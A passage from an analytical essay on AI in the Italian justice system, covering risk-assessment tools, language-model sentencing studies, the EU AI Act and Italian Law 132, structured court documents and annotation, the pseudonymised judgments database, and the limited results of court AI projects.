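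Public ownership did not make the tool fair. In its review of December 2021, the department found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white ones, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority prisoners. NPR reported the following month that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong risk category. Later reviews found that the tool's accuracy was good overall but that racial differences remained. Because PATTERN was published, however, critics could dispute specific factors and the government had to report its own errors, neither of which Loomis could count on.

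To address secrecy, Ruffolo proposes that the supplier disclose everything in confidence to a public authority, which would test the software and certify it for use in court. This might catch a badly built program, but the parties would take no part in the check, and Loomis would have received a certificate instead of the formula. For a program that influences a prison sentence, publishing the formula, as was done for PATTERN, is clearly better. Publishing a large language model's billions of parameters, however, would not let a defendant see why it gave one answer and not another.

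### A rule applied a thousand times

Santosuosso and Sartor also describe what judges should cultivate as software improves. Their example is seeing that a rule courts have applied a thousand times may be unconstitutional, which they doubted AI could do. Italian judges cannot strike down a statute themselves, but a judge who seriously doubts the constitutionality of a law that matters to the case must suspend the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court. Even a judge in a small town can therefore start the process that removes a rule for the whole country.

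They had good reason, given the software of 2022. A program trained on a thousand cases, none of which led to a referral, has no example of one to learn from. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened, puts the chance of a referral in the next case at (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or about 0.1%. Each further case in which a judge applies the rule lowers this estimate, even though applying a rule repeatedly does not make it constitutional.

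In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges but not GPT-4o. This seems to extend the doubt to language models, but University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* observes that the judges' response may reveal either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judgment and not try to replicate all of it. Sympathy may well first make a judge suspect that a settled rule is wrong, but it may also just lead a judge to favour a likeable defendant, and the experiment can't separate the two.

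The experiment also did not ask GPT-4o to look for a constitutional objection. A judge can now ask a language model for the constitutional arguments against almost any provision and get several worth considering, so the claim that AI can't see that a settled rule may be unconstitutional is no longer literally true. It is less certain that a model would raise such an objection unasked while drafting one of many routine eviction orders. Someone must also decide whether the doubt is serious enough to stop the case, and the law still requires that person to be a judge.

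*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a more recent experiment on consistency, compares sentences by language models with sentences by judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study uses the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. The study infers that properly prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges, because a model that does better on this test would be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

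That inference doesn't follow, because a model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the correct one. Suppose three judges give 12, 24 and 36 months, and a model gives 20. The model is 4 months from the judges' average of 24, while the judges are on average 8 months from it. But if the correct sentence is 36 months, the model is wrong by 16 months and the judges by only 12 on average. The result is still good evidence that models can reduce how much a sentence depends on whether the judge is harsh or lenient. But closeness to the average is the wrong test for the quality Santosuosso and Sartor had in mind, since the first judge to question a settled rule is by definition far from the average.

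In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the hope that language models could make judges more objective by supplying empirical evidence of what the words of a law mean to ordinary people. The judge would still have to choose the model, word the question, and decide whether ordinary meaning should settle the case.

### The law in 2026

European and Italian law now include much of what Santosuosso and Sartor argued for. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The high-risk class also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so the Act regulates much of the area where Santosuosso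 and Sartor were willing to let parties accept a machine's output.

The Act addresses AI's influence on decisions as well as its authority to make them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

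In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the adoption of rulings. This makes the premise about entitlement law. Gianluca Grasso, a judge at the Court of Cassation, went further in March 2026, when he told the Blavatnik School of Government that a decision made entirely by AI would at present be incompatible with the Constitution. Article 15 deals much less with influence on the judge's decisions. A judge who signs a draft without reading it has formally made every decision the article reserves, and a law could introduce Ruffolo's machine opinion without changing the article's wording.

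The article also gives the justice ministry the power to authorise the testing and use of the tools in courts until the AI Act fully applies, so any delay to the Act prolongs this power. The ministry decides after consulting agencies such as those for digital services and cybersecurity, but the law does not require it to consult the CSM, the council that governs the judiciary and protects its independence from the government. The CSM promptly asked for a role in designing the systems. De Robbio shares its concern, because whoever configures a search tool can influence judgments without the judges knowing. This complicates the case for public ownership, since in Italy the owner would probably be a ministry, and the government is a party to many lawsuits.

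In its own recommendations of October 2025, the CSM warned judges against using general-purpose chatbots for strictly judicial work and limited them to tools authorised by the ministry. In June 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government similarly reported that courts could use authorised tools only for organisational or procedural support, including legal research, summaries of public decisions and draft templates for simple matters. It also reported that judges could not upload case documents to outside platforms.

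These categories are less distinct than they look. The same survey describes a tool at the Tribunals of Genoa and Pisa, built with the Sant'Anna university school and approved by the ministry, that gives judges a benchmark for checking whether a new decision is consistent with earlier ones. This tool is hard to describe as organisational support. A draft template for a simple case can also determine the outcome if nobody changes it.

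Judges have had little time to change drafts. To keep its EU recovery money, Italy had to cut its backlog of cases by 30 June 2026, and a decree of August 2025 offered judges money and career advantages for clearing the backlogs of other courts. De Robbio fears that under such pressure, a tool that writes the reasons for decisions becomes very hard to resist. By June 2026, the government had given only preliminary approval to further decrees implementing Law 132, and none had entered into force.

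## Turning court documents into data

Tools that search, draft or predict for judges all work from documents that lawyers and judges wrote for human readers. Santosuosso wants to change how people write those documents so that software can use the contents directly.

### A page and a record

Since June 2014, lawyers in Italy's ordinary first-instance courts have had to file electronically once a new civil case is under way. A lawyer sends a PDF together with a small data file that gives the court's register the case number, the parties and the type of document. The register can then record that a filing has arrived and which case it belongs to, but the lawyer's arguments are still ordinary prose in the PDF.

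An invented judgment shows the difference. On the page it reads: "The company employed Ms B. from 2012 and dismissed her on 12 January 2021 for unjustified absence. Her medical certificate covers the days in question. The dismissal was unfair, and the company must pay her twelve months' salary at 1,800 euros a month." A word search for "absence" will find this judgment, but also every judgment that contains the phrase "in the absence of evidence". The same judgment as data looks like this:

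| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Type of dispute | Dismissal |
| Employment began | 2012 |
| Date of dismissal | 12 January 2021 |
| Employer's stated reason | Unjustified absence |
| Evidence accepted | Medical certificate |
| Finding | Unfair |
| Compensation in euros | 21,600 |

With ten thousand such records, a lawyer can find out how often courts found a dismissal for absence unfair when the worker produced a medical certificate, and what the median award was, without reading the judgments. Outcome predictors are trained on collections of records like this one. The record leaves out anything its fields don't cover. For example, if the company had argued that the certificate was false, the court's reasons for accepting it as genuine would be recorded only if the designer had included a field for them.

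### One structure for civil and criminal cases

The idea came from the Milan pilot project of 2015 to 2017, which Santosuosso coordinated for the president of the Court of Appeal. The participants concluded that civil and criminal judgments share essentially the same logical structure. Whether the case is a claim for damages or a charge of theft, the judge identifies the parties, states what one side is asking for, sets out the facts and the evidence, applies a rule and ends with an order.

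A common structure saves money because a ministry can build one design and vary its contents, rather than build and maintain dozens for different branches of law. But it hides some differences that a user of the data would need to know about. "Proved" in a criminal judgment means beyond reasonable doubt, while in a civil one it usually means more likely than not, so a criminal court may acquit a driver of causing an injury and a civil court may still order the driver to pay damages for it. Software that compared the two judgments field by field would wrongly report a contradiction.

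### The bottleneck

Courts hold millions of judgments that have no data fields, so someone has to add them. In this process, called annotation, a person reads the text and labels each passage, for example as a fact, a party's argument or a legal rule. In *Bottleneck or Crossroad?*, Santosuosso and Pinotti (2020) examined why annotation had held up legal prediction. Programs that analysed the law depended on knowledge that people had extracted from legal sources by hand, and researchers had long called this the bottleneck.

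Lawyers, judges and court staff filed more than 50 million electronic documents in Italian civil cases between 2014 and 2020. If a trained annotator needed half an hour for each, annotating them all would take 25 million hours, or nearly 15,000 years of full-time work. Annotating just 1% of them would still take almost 150 years of work.

Santosuosso and Pinotti nevertheless saw that mass of lower-court material as the great opportunity, especially in Italy. They argued that quantitative prediction will affect the legal profession only if it works on the case law of the lower courts. This is a sensible test because most disputes never reach the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not hear the witnesses again. A client who wants to know whether a judge will believe a medical certificate learns little from that court's rulings.

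Money would not solve the whole problem, because experts disagree about the labels. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues report in *Annotators-in-the-loop* that legal texts can be extremely hard to label, even for specialists. In their procedure for Italian case law, annotators state how certain they are and negotiate over the labels. Two of the team, Stefano D'Ancona and Emanuela Furiosi, also worked with Santosuosso on document templates. *Challenges and Considerations in Annotating Legal Data* (2024) reports that converting finished annotations into a structured format can also be a daunting task.

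Language models now do this kind of coding routinely, so the 15,000 years are no longer a real obstacle. Experts still disagree, however, and a model that gives only one reading of an ambiguous sentence may hide that disagreement. If a model also misread the outcome in 2% of 10 million decisions, 200,000 records would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones without going back to the text.

### Reasons as a temporary data aggregate

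Santosuosso prefers to have writers mark the parts of a document as they write it. He makes the legal case for this in a chapter of the JuLIA project's handbook, published in 2024. IUSS Pavia lists the chapter as "From 'documents' to 'data': an epochal shift in Italian justice is possible".

The chapter describes the reasons for judgment as a "temporary data aggregate". Most of what a judge puts into the reasons is already in the file. In an employment case, this might include the claimant's request, the employer's reply, a certificate and an article of the labour code. The judge selects some of these elements, connects them and explains the result. On a printed page, the elements stay where the judge put them. If they are data, the text of the judgment is one arrangement of them, made for one decision. An appeal court can then take only the disputed finding and the evidence for it, and a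 statistician can use only the dates.

Lawyers may dislike the phrase because it makes a judge's reasons sound like computer output. But giving reasons can still be an act of responsibility, as long as the judge selects and connects the elements. A data format can't guarantee that the judge does this, but it could help show it if the system recorded which elements the judge added, moved or rejected.

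The Cartabia reform, the 2022 overhaul of Italian procedure named after the justice minister Marta Cartabia, made a few small changes that opened the way to turning court documents into data. It requires lawyers and judges to write clearly and concisely. It also requires the minister to define "computer schemas" for court documents, with structured fields for the information that goes into the registers. A document that doesn't follow the schemas remains valid, but the judge may take the breach into account when deciding who pays the costs. Most commentary on the reform concerned deadlines and hearings, but these provisions mattered to Santosuosso because a statute now treated a court document as something with structured fields.

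The minister's decree of 7 August 2023 prescribes the sections that each document should have, which is useful because a heading such as "facts" or "evidence" helps software identify roughly what follows. It also asks for keywords, sets maximum lengths in characters and recommends twelve-point type. But Santosuosso found it "very poor" on the schemas themselves, and a lawyer can comply with it in full by producing a well-organised PDF rather than structured data.

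The criticism is fair, though the ministry had some reason for caution. Every firm in the country would have to adapt its software to a detailed schema, and a design mistake would be expensive to undo once millions of filings had used it. Sections are easier to change, and lawyers can follow them without buying anything.

### Templates that lawyers fill in

In 2023, Santosuosso, D'Ancona and Furiosi proposed "new-generation templates", in which lawyers mark the essential parts of their own filings for inclusion in the judgment. An ordinary template is just a form with blanks. Ms B.'s lawyer might mark the request for compensation, the date of the dismissal and the sentence about the certificate, and the company's lawyer might mark the denial and the reason for it. These passages are already in place when the judge starts to write, so the judge can concentrate on deciding between them.

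This moves annotation to the lawyer who wrote the brief and knows best what each passage is for. Someone else labelling it five years later has to guess whether a sentence is an argument or an aside. It would also help judges avoid overlooking a claim, a common mistake and a ground of appeal in Italy, where judges must rule on every claim. If each claim is a separate item, software can warn the judge that one is still unanswered without suggesting what the answer should be.

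Lawyers will mark the passages that help their clients and leave damaging admissions unmarked, and a judge short of time may read only what is marked. The other side's lawyer can mark those admissions if the template allows it and the client can afford a lawyer who reads the whole filing. The design therefore works best when both parties are well represented and worst for someone whose lawyer is careless. A judge would still need to read the whole filing, which limits the time the templates can save.

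Santosuosso's group made some progress towards building the tool. Contini (2026), in *Governare l’IA nella giustizia italiana*, a study published by Italy's National Research Council, describes an "intelligent document builder" by IUSS Pavia and the University of Milan. It was designed to work inside the software judges use for their cases, and combined logical rules with machine learning to suggest structured text.

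### Who may read the judgments

Italy had no open dataset of civil cases that researchers or small companies could download, despite the 50 million filings. Ferrari and Mustari (2023), in *The New Technologies and the Civil Justice as Commons*, also found data on civil proceedings very scarce. They treat civil justice as a commons, a shared resource that overuse can exhaust. They want a secure archive so that citizens can foresee how courts are likely to resolve a dispute and avoid pointless lawsuits.

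Santosuosso argues for access to judgments partly for the sake of equality between the parties. When judges cite earlier judgments, both sides need to be able to read them and to look for others that point the other way. If only one side or only the judge has access to a good database, the judgment may rely on a precedent that no one had a proper chance to answer. His other reason is public control. Italian courts give judgment in the name of the people, who can't check whether courts in two cities treat the same claim alike if they see only the cases that reach the newspapers.

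This conflicts with the privacy of everyone who appears in a judgment. Ms B.'s certificate may name her illness. She went to court to get her job back or be paid for losing it, and did not agree to let a future employer find the diagnosis with a search engine. A searchable archive exposes it to far more people than a public hearing does, and for as long as the archive exists. Structured data increases the danger because it makes it easy to search for workers with a given illness.

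Ferrari and Mustari answer that withholding data also has drawbacks. A system trained on data from a narrow part of the population will reproduce the distortions in that data, and researchers may need sensitive details such as ethnicity to discover whether courts or programs discriminate. They suggest that AI should rely first on non-personal data. That helps with court statistics but much less with judgments, because nearly all of them contain personal data.

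The usual compromise is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with neutral labels. Italy tried it on a large scale in December 2023. The ministry closed an archive in which lawyers could read civil judgments in full and opened a public database in which AI had removed identifying details from every decision. Judges kept access to the full texts. Contini reports that the software also deleted dates and references to earlier decisions and labelled the parties inconsistently, which made many texts almost impossible to understand.

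Removing the dates alone can make a judgment unusable. A dismissed worker in Italy generally has 60 days to contest the dismissal in writing. If a court rejects a claim because the letter came on day 63, a version without dates omits the fact that decided the case. Removing the number of a cited Court of Cassation ruling is even harder to justify, since it usually contains no information about the people in the present case.

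Commercial publishers got better terms under an agreement of July 2024, which let them download the full texts for a modest fee if they pseudonymised whatever they published. Meanwhile, two law professors, Mondini and Rescigno, challenged the new system before the administrative court for Lazio and won in April 2025. According to Contini, the court held that Italian privacy law allows redaction only in specified cases or when a person asks for it and the judge agrees, so the ministry had no power to impose it on everything. The court also said it was inconsistent to hide the texts from the public while supplying them to publishers.

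Civinini, the former president of the court of Pisa, disagreed with the ruling, arguing that a public database is different from a public trial. A ministry that publishes judgments is using personal data for a new purpose and must follow European data protection law, though its criteria for redaction should be public. This is a good argument for removing Ms B.'s name, but not for removing the reasoning along with it. Consistent labels such as "the worker" and "the company" would have protected her nearly as well, though not completely, because a local news report may be enough to identify someone from the date and place of an accident.

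After its defeat, the ministry responded by letting the applicants download the full judgments and opening the publishers' agreement to more publishers. The public database changed little apart from better search functions. It holds about 10 million decisions, of which around 3,500 have an abstract, all from only three court districts. The inequality that worried Santosuosso is now built into the system, since a judge can read a precedent in full while a lawyer without access to a publisher's service may see a version with the dates missing.

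### Results so far

ADELE, a European research project in which Sartor and Galli took part, used annotated judgments to predict court decisions. For a 2022 study, the team annotated 226 decisions on value added tax by Italian regional tax courts. It then trained programs to predict from parts of the text whether the court had upheld or rejected a request, and compared how informative those parts were.

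Annotation was slow, so there are only 226 decisions, and the results can only be rough. If the researchers tested a program on every decision in turn and it got 70% right, chance alone would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The margin would be larger if they set aside only a fifth of the decisions for testing.

A more serious problem is that the texts were all final decisions. The judge who summarised the request and the arguments already knew who had won, and may have described the losing argument more briefly or less sympathetically. A lawyer who wants a forecast has only the filings. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments in 2023 and found that only about 7% predicted court decisions using only information available before the ruling. In earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and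 two colleagues got about 75% of outcomes right on average, but between 58% and 68% when they trained the program on older cases and tested it on later ones. Santosuosso's templates would help because they would produce structured data from the filings, before the case is decided.

Little of this research has reached the courts. A national programme gave six university consortia about 50 million euros to reorganise court offices and reduce the backlog, and several of them experimented with AI. Contini found that the demonstrations and applications they described were either not available online or did not seem to work. The one exception was a University of Bologna prototype for searching a set of seven judgments, which were labelled in a standard legal format, much as the record of Ms B.'s case was.

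Santosuosso's own projects did no better. The document builder never became available for general use. It belonged to Next Generation UPP, the consortium for north-western Italy, which Ferrari and Mustari had praised in 2023 as a good start. Contini found no significant trace of activities, publications or prototypes from a separate agreement between IUSS Pavia and the Court of Cassation. The study relies mainly on public documents, so it could have missed a tool that a few judges use internally, but such a tool would not have changed how Italian lawyers write.

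The ministry spent its own, larger budget on a different approach. Its plans under the EU recovery programme, worth 169 million euros, include digitising 7.75 million case files and building a "data lake", which stores documents in their original form and structures them only when someone queries them. This is almost the reverse of Santosuosso's method. Lawyers do not have to change how they work, and language models have made the approach far more practical than it was when the ministry planned it in 2021. However, software has to infer afterwards what a filing meant, whereas a template would have let the author specify it. The ministry launched the civil justice part in December 2025, mainly for statistics, and Contini still could not establish whether the lake is meant for the ministry's managers, for judges or for both.

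Apart from the database and part of the data lake, the only AI application that Contini found in real use was Microsoft Copilot. Judges received it in the spring of 2025 as part of their office software, without clear limits or general training. The ministry began presenting it as a voluntary trial only in January 2026. Judges got a general language model, which doesn't need structured documents, before they got any of the tools that Italian researchers had designed for them.

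None of this refutes Santosuosso's programme, which no Italian court has tried at scale, but it suggests why small projects may never show that it works. A template saves the judge time only if both lawyers use it, and a dataset becomes useful only when it holds thousands of cases, so a pilot with a few volunteers takes most of the work and brings few of the benefits. Someone with authority over all the courts has to require the format, and the 2023 decree was the opportunity to do so.

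### Trial and error

Santosuosso and Sartor argued in 2022 that courts should proceed by trial and error, because failing to innovate can also do harm. This harm is easy to overlook because no one in particular is to blame for it. CEPEJ put the time to resolve a contested civil case at first instance in Italy at 674 days in 2020. A worker like Ms B. who waits that long for a year's salary is harmed by the existing system. If courts could use only proven tools, she would keep waiting, because nobody can prove a tool without trying it.

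Trial and error requires that people can see the errors and easily reverse them. The judgments database met neither condition. The ministry replaced the old archive for the whole country at once, lawyers protested within weeks, and it took a court case of more than a year to establish that the redaction was unlawful. If the ministry had kept the archive open and tried the software in one district, the missing dates would have come to light just as quickly and done far less damage. The university projects were small enough to fail safely, but most left nothing that others could test. A trial of the templates could avoid both problems by covering one court and one common type of case, such as dismissals, and publishing how long the judgments took and how many claims the judges overlooked, with and without the templates.
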